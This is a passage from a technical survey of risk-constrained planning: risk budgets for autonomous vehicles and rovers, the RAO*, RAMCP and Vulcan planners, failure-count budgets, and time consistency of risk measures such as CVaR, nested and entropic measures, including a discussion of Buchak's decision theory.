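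2. Look for the cheapest plan over the next N steps whose total risk fits within the budget. The risk of each planned step is the chance of a collision there, plus the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there.
3. If such a plan exists, choose its first action and subtract that action's risk from the budget, including the risk of the emergency stop.
4. If no such plan exists, brake as hard as possible, or stay still if the vehicle has already stopped. Subtract nothing.
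5. Carry out the action, update the belief state with the new observation, and add δ to the budget.
6. Return to step 2, until T steps have passed.

For example, suppose the budget is 1% and δ is zero. An action with a 0.1% chance of collision and a 0.3% chance of collision during a stop afterwards leaves a budget of 0.6%. The 0.3% already covers the risk of stopping if the vehicle then has to stop, but the method doesn't add it back if no stop is needed, which makes the method somewhat cautious.

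A new observation changes the belief state, which can change the estimated risk of a plan, but it doesn't directly change the budget. If an oncoming truck turns away, many plans become less risky, so more of them fit within the same budget.

The proof that the algorithm meets the bound is by induction. From any step at which a plan exists, a collision can happen on the next move, during an emergency stop, or later. The amount subtracted from the budget bounds the combined probability of the first two. By the induction hypothesis, the remaining budget plus future top-ups bounds the probability of a later collision. Adding these bounds gives the current budget plus δ for each remaining step, which is ρ₀ + δT at the start. The proof assumes that an acceptable plan exists at the start and that the model's probabilities are correct.

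It also counts a stopped vehicle as safe, even if something then hits it. That assumption is more reasonable in a yard of slow trucks than on a motorway.

The top-up changes when the rover can take risks. Suppose the rover starts with a budget of 0.5%, gets another 0.5% after each crossing, and takes the short route whenever its budget covers the risk, ignoring emergency stops. It takes the long route on the first two crossings while its budget builds up, then the short route on the third, fifth, seventh and ninth. It makes four short crossings, as it did under the 5% limit, but it can't make them one after another.

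However, unused allowance accumulates without limit. A vehicle that sits still for a long time can build up a large budget and use it all on one manoeuvre. The interval risk bound permits this because it is always measured from the start. An operator could prevent this by capping the budget.

### Driving tests

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others in a simulated trailer yard, where a bus-sized vehicle had to pass a junction while another vehicle turned left. The chance of collision was limited to 1% for the whole task, and this risk budget was not replenished during the task. Each algorithm could plan up to 25 seconds ahead, and those that replanned did so once a second. The table gives the results of 1,000 trials per algorithm.

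| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost of the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh limit, ignoring future observations | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans with a fresh limit, assuming the likeliest observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

One of the planners with a fresh limit had the lowest collision rate. This is consistent with the racetrack argument, because the junction had only one dangerous moment and the planner could not use its allowance repeatedly. The planner was also overcautious, because it planned as if it would never see the other vehicle again.

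The collision rates are too close to show much on their own. A planner with a true collision rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in 1,000 trials about 8% of the time, so the optimistic planner's true rate may be within the limit. The record of budgets is more informative because it shows that both planners with fresh limits sometimes took more than 1% of risk in total, while the risk-budget planner never did.

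A second simulation had a stricter limit of one in a million, which the researchers estimated to be roughly one expected collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards. The vehicle had to turn left behind one truck while a second truck approached. The second truck would turn right with probability 0.7 or go straight with probability 0.3. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the cost of the cautious planner with a fresh limit. No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but that is too few to test a limit of one in a million, so for limits this strict the safety claim depends on the proof and the accuracy of the model.

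The researchers also ran the algorithm on a real 12-tonne autonomous truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles. The truck replanned 20 times a second and stayed within its risk budget. It used most of that budget at the turn when the other vehicle turned too. The fixed allowance was one in 100,000, and the top-up was one in a million per step. If each replanning counts as a step, the top-ups would add up to about 7% over an hour. The actual risk may be far lower than this ceiling, but anyone who sets δ should multiply it by the number of steps in a working day.

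### Observations that bring bad news

So far, the only observation has been that the rover survived. Suppose that after four short crossings its camera shows loose rock ahead, which raises the chance of loss on each remaining long crossing to 0.5%. The six crossings now have a 3.0% chance of loss, and the rover has only 1.1% of its risk budget left, so no way of continuing meets the limit.

The original plan may still have been sound. A probability of failure calculated at the start is an average over everything the rover might observe on the way, including observations that raise that probability. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) points out that a vehicle can reach states from which its remaining chance of staying safe is below the level required for the whole mission. A controller that required the original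 level every time it replanned could therefore have no permitted action, even though the mission as a whole was within its limit.

A planner can prepare for this by dividing the allowed risk among possible observations in advance. The plan then forms a tree that branches wherever the agent might see different things. RAO\*, the search algorithm of Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues, sets a limit for each branch by turning the execution-risk formula round. If the current limit is Δ, the immediate risk is r, and observation o has probability P(o) provided nothing fails now, the risk after o can be at most

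Δ(o) = [ (Δ − r)/(1 − r) − Σ P(o′) h(o′) ] / P(o)

The sum runs over the other possible observations o′, and h(o′) is an optimistic estimate of the risk after each of them. The first term is the conditioning rule again. The rest of the formula reserves the estimated minimum risk for the other branches and gives branch o what remains.

Suppose the rover has a 5% limit and takes a crossing with a 1% risk. That leaves an average of 4.04% for later. It will then see clear ground with probability 0.8 or loose rock with probability 0.2. If the safest plan on clear ground has a 0.5% risk, the branch with loose rock can have a risk of up to (4.04 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.2 = 18.2%. If the safest plan on loose rock has a 2% risk, the branch with clear ground can have a risk of up to 4.55%. The search can discard any option whose risk exceeds these limits even on an optimistic estimate.

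The two maximums can't both be used, because together they would give an average risk of 7.3%. Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, so the search still has to add up the risk of the complete plan. The example also shows that a plan can meet the limit even when an unlikely branch has a high risk.

Once the agent has chosen a plan and made an observation, it needs a new risk limit for the branch it is on. The RAMCP planner in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* uses the risk that the plan had already assigned to that observation. If a rover's plan accepted an 8% risk on loose rock and 3% on clear ground, the limit becomes 8% or 3% depending on what the rover sees. The agent therefore neither gets a fresh allowance nor gets stuck after a bad observation it had planned for.

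In RAMCP, failure means earning less than a target total reward, so the target changes as well. After each reward, the planner subtracts it from the target and divides the result by the discount factor. If the target is 10, the reward is 3 and the discount factor is 0.95, the new target is 7/0.95, or about 7.4.

If RAMCP can't find a plan within the limit, it minimises risk from then on and can report that it has done so. Minimising risk is sensible in that case, but the report matters because the limit no longer holds and the operator may prefer to stop the mission.

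### Checking each history separately

Dividing risk among branches makes planning slow, because the risk allowed on one branch depends on what the plan does on all the others. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) avoids this with a condition that a planner can check separately for each possible history.

For a history in which nothing fails, S is the product of the chances of surviving each action. The sequence execution risk is (1 − S)/S, the odds of failure along that history. For four short and six long crossings, S is 0.9548 and the odds are 4.7%.

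The calculation uses odds because histories ending in failure count as zero, so the values for surviving histories must be higher for the average to equal the execution risk. The rover survives with probability 0.9548, and 0.9548 × 4.7% gives 4.5%, the plan's execution risk. Ayton and Williams prove that the average over all histories always equals the execution risk, so if no surviving history exceeds the limit, the execution risk can't exceed it either.

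After four short crossings, this condition would leave the rover a risk of 0.9%, slightly less than subtraction does. More importantly, the rover can't use the unused risk from a safe branch on a dangerous one. Under a fixed 5% limit, it could not accept an 18% risk on loose rock, however unlikely loose rock was. This rules out some plans that meet the limit on average, though many operators would welcome that.

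The algorithm Vulcan combines this condition with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a large tree by sampling the branches that look most promising. When a sampled history breaks the condition, Vulcan deletes the last action in that history and continues the search. If it has deleted every action available at a point in the tree, it also deletes the action that led there.

Ayton and Williams tested it on a game with three slot machines, each of which had a small chance of breaking down and ending the game. The player didn't know how often each machine paid its larger prize, so it updated its beliefs after every play. A win changed its estimate of a machine's value but not the chance of a breakdown, so the player tracked risk separately from its beliefs about prizes.

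With ten plays and a 1.25% limit on breakdowns, RAO\* found the best deterministic policy in 3,516 seconds. Vulcan reliably found a complete policy in 310 seconds, with an average reward 1.2% below the best. For games of up to seven plays, RAO\* was about twice as fast. Vulcan is therefore mainly useful for large problems. In a simulated exploration task with about 35 trillion possible histories, it produced a policy in three minutes. If Vulcan stops too early, some branches have no plan, and it guarantees the limit only for the part of the tree it has checked.

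Vulcan returns only deterministic policies, partly because people find them easier to understand and repeat. This restriction can reduce the average reward. In a maze task with a 41% limit on the chance of missing the target, RAMCP's average reward was 1,167 with randomised policies and 645 with deterministic ones.

### Letting the limit rise with the reward

Vulcan also allows the risk limit to rise with the mission's expected reward, but never at an increasing rate. Ayton and Williams argue that a fixed limit is too crude for a vehicle such as one exploring the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. A strict limit would keep the vehicle away from obstacles even when the best samples are next to them.

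In one version, the chance of failure is limited to 0.2% per unit of expected reward, so a mission with an expected reward of 4 units is allowed up to a 0.8% chance of failure. This restores some of the flexibility of a penalty while keeping an explicit limit.

The risk limit depends on the total reward for the mission, including what the vehicle has already collected. In the exploration test, the vehicle could pass through a narrow gap between two obstacles only if that total was high enough. On one simulated trip, it went through because its earlier samples had been good, although it found nothing especially valuable in the gap. If the vehicle has already sent its data home, those samples are safe and give it no reason to accept more danger. An operator would do better to let the limit depend on what the vehicle can still gain.

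### Counting failures instead of probabilities

When failures are survivable, the operator can limit how many happen. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding the best settings for an industrial drill. A few bad settings will break drill bits, but these failures help to find settings that drill faster.

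Their method has a budget of B failures in T trials. Before each trial, it sets a required probability ρ that the trial will be safe. A low ρ permits risky experiments, and a high ρ keeps the search near settings that are known to work. After each trial, the method adjusts z, the point on a standard normal curve that has probability ρ below it:

change in z = (z_safe − z) × F/ΔB + (z_risk − z) × ΔB/(2ΔT)

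F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 if it didn't, ΔB is the number of failures left, and ΔT is the number of trials left. The values z_safe and z_risk correspond to required safety of 99% and 1%.

The first term applies only after a failure. It moves z a tenth of the way to the safe end if ten failures remain, half of the way if two remain, and all of the way if one remains. The second term moves z toward the risky end, and moves it further when many failures remain relative to the number of trials left. With a starting required safety of 50% and 50 trials left, the rule gives these results.

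| Failures left after the trial | Required safety if the trial failed | Required safety if it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 52% | 42% |
| 2 | 87% | 48% |
| 1 | 99% | 49% |

When no failures are left, the method requires 99% safety for all the remaining trials. When ρ is 50% or lower, it may try settings outside the known safe areas, though it still favors those less likely to fail.

Marco and colleagues tested this on mathematical functions with known best values, allowing ten failures in 100 trials and repeating each test 50 times. On a function with six variables, the average gap between the best safe result found and the true best was 0.09, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for two methods that ignore the number of failures left. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between 0.09 and 0.14 may be due to chance. The method had a clearer advantage in safe trials, completing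 an average of 90 compared with 61 and 68, because it didn't use up its failures so early. On a harder function with ten variables, all three methods completed fewer safe trials, with 28 for this method and 15 and 16 for the others.

A failure count reduces the budget only when a failure occurs, so a learner that takes a large risk without failing keeps its whole budget. Under a probability budget, like the one for Huang and colleagues' vehicle, the risk would be deducted even if no failure followed. Counting failures is reasonable for drill bits, because the operator pays only for bits that break. It would be a bad rule for a vehicle that could kill someone, because the budget would not shrink until someone had died.

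The number of failures can also exceed the number allowed. With 50 trials to go and no more failures allowed, requiring each trial to be at least 99% safe still leaves about a 40% chance of another failure if every trial is exactly 99% safe.

### Budgets in recent planners

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use "budget" for several different things, only some of which carry over from one step to the next. In *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025), a robot decides at every step which sensors to switch on, to save energy while keeping its position error small. It forecasts the error along its next stretch of path, averages the worst 5% of the forecast, and compares the result with a "risk budget", a cap that applies anew at each step. A separate setting, ε, limits how often the robot may exceed the cap in the long run. A penalty for violations, adjusted during training, enforces that limit.

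The warehouse robot that Arief and colleagues tested becomes more cautious after a contact. But unlike a learner that is allowed only a set number of failures, it has no limit on total contacts.

Other planners still solve a new short problem at every step. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses receding horizon control for robots among moving obstacles, with a chance constraint on each short plan. This is a good way to react quickly, but the racetrack argument applies to any such design that doesn't carry the risk already used from one plan to the next. In those designs, a low risk per plan is a poor guide to the risk of a long task.

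*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves that a replanning controller keeps a system safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Part of the proof shows that the controller never runs out of acceptable plans. At each new step, it can form one by taking the previous plan, dropping the action already carried out, and adding a final action that keeps the system in a safe set. The guarantee depends on a tight estimate of how far the system might stray from its planned path.

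*Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) deals with an agent that doesn't know which of several models of the world is correct. Its planner keeps a set of models that fit the observations well enough, and it accepts a plan only if the probability of failure is at most δ under every model in the set. Among the plans that pass, it chooses the one with the best worst-case chance of success. If none pass, it takes the least risky option, as RAMCP does.

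Suppose the allowed risk of failure, δ, is 5%, and a plan has a 2% chance of failure under one model and 9% under another. The planner rejects the plan while both models are plausible, but can accept it once observations rule out the more dangerous model, even though δ is still 5%.

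## Whether a risk policy stays consistent over time

New evidence often gives an agent good reason to change its plan, but a time-consistent agent doesn't abandon its plan when nothing has surprised it. Without time consistency, an agent might consider everything that could happen, pick the plan it judges best, and then reject that plan as soon as one of those things happens.

### Consistent measures and consistent policies

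Time consistency can be a property of a risk measure or of a policy. For measures, Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, explain the usual definition as follows. If two streams of costs are identical up to some later time, and the first is sure to be at least as good as the second from then on, the first should not be worse now. For total costs Z and W, with ρ₀ as the assessment now and ρ₁ as the assessment after the next observation:

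if ρ₁(Z) ≤ ρ₁(W) whatever the agent observes, then ρ₀(Z) ≤ ρ₀(W)

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that this is equivalent to the equation ρ₀(Z) = ρ₀(ρ₁(Z)). In other words, replacing each possible future with the sure cost that the agent would then consider equally bad leaves its assessment today unchanged. Expected cost satisfies this equation because the probability-weighted average of the averages in each state is the overall average.

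A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and the rest of it is still optimal at every later point. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) defines consistency separately for risk measures and for policies, and a consistent measure can have an inconsistent optimal policy. For example, an agent might rank plans by their worst possible cost, which is a consistent measure. In a storm it will pay 10 whatever it does, and in fair weather it can choose to pay 3 or 8. A policy of paying 8 in fair weather is optimal at the start, because the worst cost is 10 either way, but it stops being optimal once the weather turns out fair. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique.

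An inconsistent measure can also be harmless in a particular problem, for example if one plan costs less than the others in every case.

### A limit that breaks halfway

Suppose a rover's chance of loss must not exceed 5%. The rover will find clear ground with probability 90% or loose rock with probability 10%. Its plan carries no risk on clear ground, but on loose rock it will try to reach a valuable sample, with a 50% chance of being lost. At the start, the overall chance of loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50% = 5%, so the plan meets the limit.

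If the rover then finds loose rock, its execution risk is 50%. If it applies the 5% limit again from that point, it has to give up the sample, even though its original probabilities were right and already included the chance of finding loose rock.

The original plan was sensible because it took all the allowed risk where the risk was most useful. Suppose the attempt on loose rock is worth an average of 50 points, while a shortcut on clear ground is worth an average of 2 points and has a 5% chance of loss. At the start, the attempt adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 points to the plan's expected value. A rover that applies the limit afresh skips the attempt and takes the shortcut, which adds only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and still carries a 4.5% chance of loss.

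### A reversal under CVaR

CVaR, the average over a stated worst fraction of cases, can produce a similar reversal even without a limit. Suppose an agent will enter state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 costs nothing. In state 1, the agent can follow plan X, which costs 10 or 0 with equal probability, or plan Y, which always costs 9. The agent minimises the average cost over the worst half of cases.

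| Plan | CVaR at the start | CVaR once state 1 is reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 5 | 10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |

At the start, X has a one-in-four chance of costing 10, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between costs of 10 and 0. Y costs 9 in exactly half of all cases. The agent therefore plans to follow X. Once it reaches state 1, every outcome in the worst half for X costs 10, so the agent switches to Y.

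The reversal happens because state 1 makes up half of all cases. At the start, the agent can treat the whole of state 1 as the worst half and average X's good and bad results there, as a risk-neutral agent would. Once it reaches state 1, it counts only the worst half of the results there. In *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, Chow and Pavone (2015) cite an investment problem with the same pattern, in which a risk-averse investor shows risk-neutral preferences at intermediate stages.

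Switching leaves the agent worse off by its original standard, with a CVaR of 9 instead of 5. Its average cost also rises from 2.5 to 4.5. At the start, the agent would accept an added cost of up to 4 to make the switch impossible.

Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) note in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* that an agent using a time-inconsistent risk measure may seek losses on purpose. Suppose an agent scores plans by their average gain minus 0.02 times the variance, and has an even chance of winning 100 or nothing. Planning to keep any winnings scores 50 − 50 = 0, while planning to throw half of them away scores 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. The best plan at the start is therefore to throw away 50 after a win, but once the agent has won, doing so only reduces its gain.

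An agent may also judge a position too risky now even though it is certain to find it acceptable later. For example, suppose instead that state 1 has a one-in-four chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs nothing, while state 2 always costs 10. The CVaR over the worst half is 12.5 at the start but 10 in either state. An agent with a cap of 11 would therefore reject the position today, even though it would accept it tomorrow in either state. Singh and colleagues add that an inconsistent measure can make a problem seem solvable within a risk limit even though it will become unsolvable in every possible future.

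### Committing to the first plan

One response is to keep the original objective and give the agent enough memory to follow it. The rover, for example, would carry the 50% allowance into the loose-rock branch, as the planner RAMCP does. For CVaR, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed a method in 2011 that uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which adds a trial cut-off s to the average excess over s divided by the size of the worst fraction. For a fixed s, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which its total cost exceeds s. Uğurlu (2018) explains in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* that the agent has to know only its current state and s minus the costs it has already incurred. If it starts with a cut-off of 8 and incurs a cost of 3, it continues with a cut-off of 5. Once the remaining cut-off reaches zero, every further cost counts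 in full, so the agent becomes risk-neutral.

In the example, the best cut-off is 0. The expected excess under X is 2.5, so the CVaR is 0 + 2 × 2.5 = 5, as we found before. An agent that enters state 1 with a cut-off of 0 compares an expected cost of 5 for X with 9 for Y, so it keeps to X.

The agent has to search over cut-offs as well as policies, and a bad cut-off can undo the benefit. With a cut-off of 8.5, the expected excess in state 1 is 0.75 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the agent would choose Y. Uğurlu simplifies the search by setting the cut-off in advance from the value at risk of some reference policy, but calls this choice heuristic.

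Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler found that an agent can also carry the original objective forward by updating the worst fraction. The worst half of all cases under X can consist of all of state 1 and none of state 2. The agent therefore enters state 1 with a worst fraction of 100%, averages over every outcome there, and again prefers X. This approach is attractive to programmers because the fraction always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total of costs may be unbounded.

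However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that a popular algorithm based on this idea can give the wrong answer. The decomposition correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy. But to find the best policy, the algorithm first picks the best action for each possible worst fraction, then looks for the worst way to divide the weight between states. Reversing the order can produce a value that no policy achieves.

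The error appears if we change the example so that Y costs 8 and state 2 always costs 4. The CVaR at the start is then 7 for X and 8 for Y, so the best achievable value is 7, but the algorithm returns 6.5. It calculates this value as if the agent would choose Y when state 1 gets less than 62.5% of the weight and X when it gets more. But the weight is only a step in the calculation, so the agent can't see it before choosing.

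Hau and colleagues trace the error to a 2015 paper whose method several others adopted, including one on planning the motion of automated vehicles. Using a finer grid of fractions does not fix the error. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a related example with three possible actions. A single policy based on the current fraction would have to take all three actions in the same state, at a fraction of 0.5, to be optimal for agents that started with fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids these problems but requires more computation.

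The other drawback of commitment is that the agent must sometimes act against its current assessment. In state 1 it follows X, although Y has a lower CVaR from there on. Two agents in the same state can also act differently because one had larger losses on the way there.

### Building a measure from single steps

Nested risk measures avoid the reversal by changing what the agent minimises. They apply a one-step measure repeatedly, starting with the last step:

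ρ(C₀, C₁, …, C_T) = C₀ + ρ₀(C₁ + ρ₁(C₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(C_T)…))

Here C₀ is the cost now, C_T is the cost at the end, and each one-step measure uses what the agent will know at that time. Any measure built this way from monotone one-step measures is time-consistent. Andrzej Ruszczyński proved a converse in 2010. According to *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Jiang and Powell, 2017), he showed that every time-consistent measure has this nested form if a stream of zero costs has zero risk and a cost known now adds its own amount to the risk.

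With CVaR over the worst half of outcomes as the one-step measure, state 1 has a loss of 10 under X and 9 under Y. Applying CVaR again at the start gives the same values, so the agent plans to follow Y and does so when it reaches state 1.

A nested measure can still depend on the whole past, which makes planning slow. Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures are nested measures in which each one-step assessment depends only on the present state and the probabilities of the next state. The agent can then work backward as in an ordinary Markov decision process, with no extra memory.

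A drawback of nesting is that it makes the measure more cautious with each step. The worst half of the worst half is the worst quarter, and with more steps the measure soon approaches the worst case. For example, if ten fair coin tosses each cost 1 or 0, the total averages 5, and its CVaR over the worst half is about 6.2. The nested version gives 10, the cost of losing every toss, which has a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

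A planner can soften this by mixing each one-step CVaR with the average. If CVaR gets a weight of 20%, each toss counts as 0.6 and ten tosses count as 6, which is close to the ordinary CVaR. But over 100 tosses the same mixture gives 60, while the ordinary CVaR is about 54. A weight that matches the operator's caution over ten tosses is therefore too cautious over a hundred.

Nesting also affects limits. Chow and Pavone put the nested measure in a constraint and treat the threshold as part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a new threshold for every state it could reach next. The current cost plus the one-step risk of the new thresholds must not exceed the current threshold. If the one-step measure is the average, the rover's 5% limit can become 0% on clear ground and 50% on loose rock. If the measure is CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, a 50% chance of loss on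 loose rock counts as certain loss, and the risk of the whole plan is 20%.

Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, report criticism that nested measures are hard to elicit, interpret and justify, and can be too conservative. Jiang and Powell's interpretation of a nested measure, as the sure cost the agent would accept now in place of the remaining uncertain costs, partly answers this criticism. The interpretation is clear enough for one step, but few operators could say whether "the worst half of the worst half of the worst half" matches their attitude to a mission's total cost. Ordinary CVaR of the total cost is easier to explain.

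### Why the entropic measure is special

The entropic risk measure, which comes from exponential utility, avoids both the reversal and the need for extra memory. Its parameter α sets how cautious the agent is. The table shows the measure applied to plans X and Y from the original problem.

| α | X at the start | Y at the start | X in state 1 | Y in state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
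| 1 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The mildly cautious agent prefers X at both times, and the very cautious one prefers Y at both times. Nesting the entropic measure also gives the same number as applying it once to the total.

Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under certain conditions, only entropic measures combine these properties. The conditions are as follows:

1. The measure is monotone, gives a cost of zero a risk of zero, and rises by exactly the amount of any sure extra cost.
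2. It is relevant, which means that any positive chance of a positive cost counts as a positive risk.
3. It is law invariant, which means that the assessment at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final total.
4. It is time-consistent.
5. The model of chance is rich enough to provide fresh continuous randomness at each step.

The family includes expected cost (α = 0) and the worst case (the limit as α goes to infinity). Convexity rules out the family's risk-seeking members. The original theorem assumed an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove that two periods are enough.

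*A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) explains that law invariance and time consistency, together with strict monotonicity and continuity, already force the measure to be the certainty equivalent of some utility function. Adding the requirement that a sure extra cost raise the measure by exactly that cost leaves only linear and exponential utility, as Howard and Matheson had noted. Without this requirement, an agent with logarithmic utility of final wealth is also consistent, but it must keep track of its wealth.

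Uğurlu notes that expected cost and the worst case are the only law-invariant coherent measures that equal their own nested versions, so CVaR at any level between those two extremes does not equal its nested version.

Even an entropic agent becomes inconsistent if α, which sets its caution, varies over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that an agent that grows less cautious never accepts something today that it is sure to reject tomorrow, but may reject something today that it is sure to accept tomorrow. The reverse holds for an agent that grows more cautious.

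The theorem is a strong argument for entropic measures only if law invariance is a reasonable requirement. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that the requirement is too strong because it ignores when the agent learns the outcome. A one-in-four chance of paying 10 has the same distribution whether the agent learns the result all at once or in two stages, but nested CVaR over the worst half rates it at 5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

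They propose a weaker requirement, that the assessment depend only on the distribution and how information arrives. Under a technical continuity condition, the time-consistent measures that meet this requirement are exactly those built backward from law-invariant one-step measures, so nested CVaR qualifies. Their proposal seems right for an agent that can act on early information or needs to keep money in reserve while it waits. It is harder to defend when the agent has no decisions left and only the final total matters, because the order in which the agent learns things then doesn't affect that total.

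### The dynamic argument against Buchak's theory

Buchak's theory, in which an agent weights improvements by a function r of their probability, leads to the same kind of reversal. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money faces a coin toss that pays $100 on heads. On tails, the agent can take $30 or accept a second toss that pays $100 or nothing.

Before the first toss, a plan to gamble if the coin lands tails gives a three-in-four chance of $100, which is worth 0.75² × 100 = $56.25 to this agent. A plan to take the $30 guarantees $30 and gives a half chance of $70 more, which is worth 30 + 0.25 × 70 = $47.50. The agent therefore plans to gamble. But if the coin lands tails, the gamble is then worth only $25, so the agent takes the $30.

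Critics use cases like this to argue that the theory cannot be an account of rational choice. Suppose the agent plans to take $30, and someone asks $8 to exchange this plan for the plan to gamble. The agent accepts, because 56.25 − 8 is more than 47.50. If the coin lands tails, the same person asks $4 to exchange the gamble for $30, and the agent accepts again. It ends up with $92 after heads or $18 after tails, when it could have had $100 or $30 without trading. An agent that maximises expected utility would never make both trades.

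This trick works only on a naive agent, which makes plans without considering whether it will follow them. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. It knows it would take the $30 after tails, so it treats the plan to gamble as unavailable and refuses to pay the $8. Engineers and economists use the same idea when they treat the decision-maker at each stage as a separate player in a game. They work back from the last player's choice to the first, with each player choosing the best action given what later players will do. Haskell and colleagues mention that researchers have solved some portfolio problems with a penalty on variance this way.

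Sophistication prevents exploitation, but the agent settles for a plan worth $47.50 when it would have preferred one worth $56.25. It would pay up to $8.75 for a contract that forced it to gamble. It would also refuse free information. If it could choose between the $30 and the gamble before the first toss, it would commit to the gamble, so it would rather not be told the result of the toss before choosing. Buchak accepts that an agent can have good reason to avoid free evidence, but many decision theorists consider this a serious objection to a theory.

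The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different reply, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent plans to gamble and, after tails, follows the plan because it adopted it earlier. It carries out the plan it ranked highest, doesn't pay for a contract, and has no reason to avoid information.

Critics ask what reason the agent has to gamble once the coin has landed tails, since the $100 for heads is no longer possible and the agent would now rather have $30. A defender can answer that the agent cares about the whole plan, which had only a one-in-four chance of paying nothing with the gamble included. This is the dispute over the independence axiom again, with the alternatives now separated in time. Someone who thinks outcomes that didn't happen should not influence later choices will find resolute choice irrational. Buchak's theory already allows such outcomes to matter when the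 agent evaluates a single gamble, so someone who accepts the theory can naturally let them matter later too.

A machine can be resolute by storing its plan, or by carrying a cut-off forward as Bäuerle and Ott's method does. People find this harder because they may be tempted to change their minds. A resolute machine's behaviour after tails will look wrong to anyone who doesn't know about the earlier toss, which is a drawback for the operator.

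### Is inconsistency a defect?

Whether a policy is consistent depends on the measure used to judge it later. X is inconsistent if the agent applies CVaR over the worst half again in state 1, but consistent if the agent updates the fraction to 100%. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) show how to construct later measures under which almost any given policy is time-consistent.

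For each alternative, their method finds the outcomes in which the given policy costs no more than the alternative does, and assesses costs on those outcomes alone. In symbols, with Z̄ for the cost of the given policy, and C(π) for the outcomes in which it does at least as well as alternative π, the new measure is

ρ̃(Z) = sup over π of ρ(Z − Z̄, given C(π))

where the supremum is the highest value over all alternatives. The given policy scores zero because its cost cancels out, and no alternative can score less than zero. The method requires ρ to be law invariant, monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous. It also requires that, at every step, each alternative has some chance of costing at least as much as the given policy.

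The construction is valid, but it does little to justify any particular policy because it works equally well for rival policies. If the given policy is X, the method uses the outcome where X costs 0 and Y costs 9 more, so X scores 0 and Y scores 9. If the given policy is Y, the method uses the outcome where X costs 10, so Y scores 0 and X scores 1. Each policy is consistent under the measure built for it.

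The method can even favor a terrible policy, because it compares costs one step at a time. Suppose a rover can make a repair now at a cost of 1, or skip it and incur a cost of 100 at the next step. Skipping has the lower cost now, so it meets the condition. At the next step, the method compares the cost of 100 with the policy's own cost of 100 and counts it as zero. Skipping therefore scores 0 and repairing scores 1.

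Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law invariant. The best reading of their result is that consistency with some measure is very weak evidence that a policy is good. An updated cut-off or fraction is a better standard for later choices because the agent derives it from its original objective, not from whatever policy it is following.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that time consistency is incompatible with learning over a lifetime because it prevents new observations from changing how risky one option is relative to another. But time consistency only rules out a change of preference that the agent is sure to make whatever it learns. Suppose an outdoor event costs 0 if it stays dry and 10 if it rains, and an indoor one always costs 4. Expected cost is a time-consistent measure, yet an agent that minimises it prefers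 the indoor event when there is an even chance of rain and switches to the outdoor one if it learns that the day will be dry. Rojas and Lee's objection is more convincing for an agent whose attitude to risk itself changes in ways it didn't foresee, since no plan made at the start could allow for that.

Singh and colleagues argue that consistency is desirable in automatic controllers, whether or not inconsistency is acceptable in people. Their case is strong for naive controllers that replan often, but much weaker for controllers that keep their original standard throughout. A naive controller can repeatedly abandon its plans and end up with a result that was unacceptable by its original standard.

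For the rover on loose rock, the right response depends on what the 5% limit was for. If the operator promised a sponsor a 95% chance of the rover surviving the mission, attempting the sample keeps that promise, and the rover should go ahead. But if a crew will join the rover only when it finds loose rock, they would face a 50% chance of disaster, however unlikely loose rock was at the start. A separate limit for that case would then be justified, even though it rules out the original plan.

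## Limits when the probabilities themselves are uncertain

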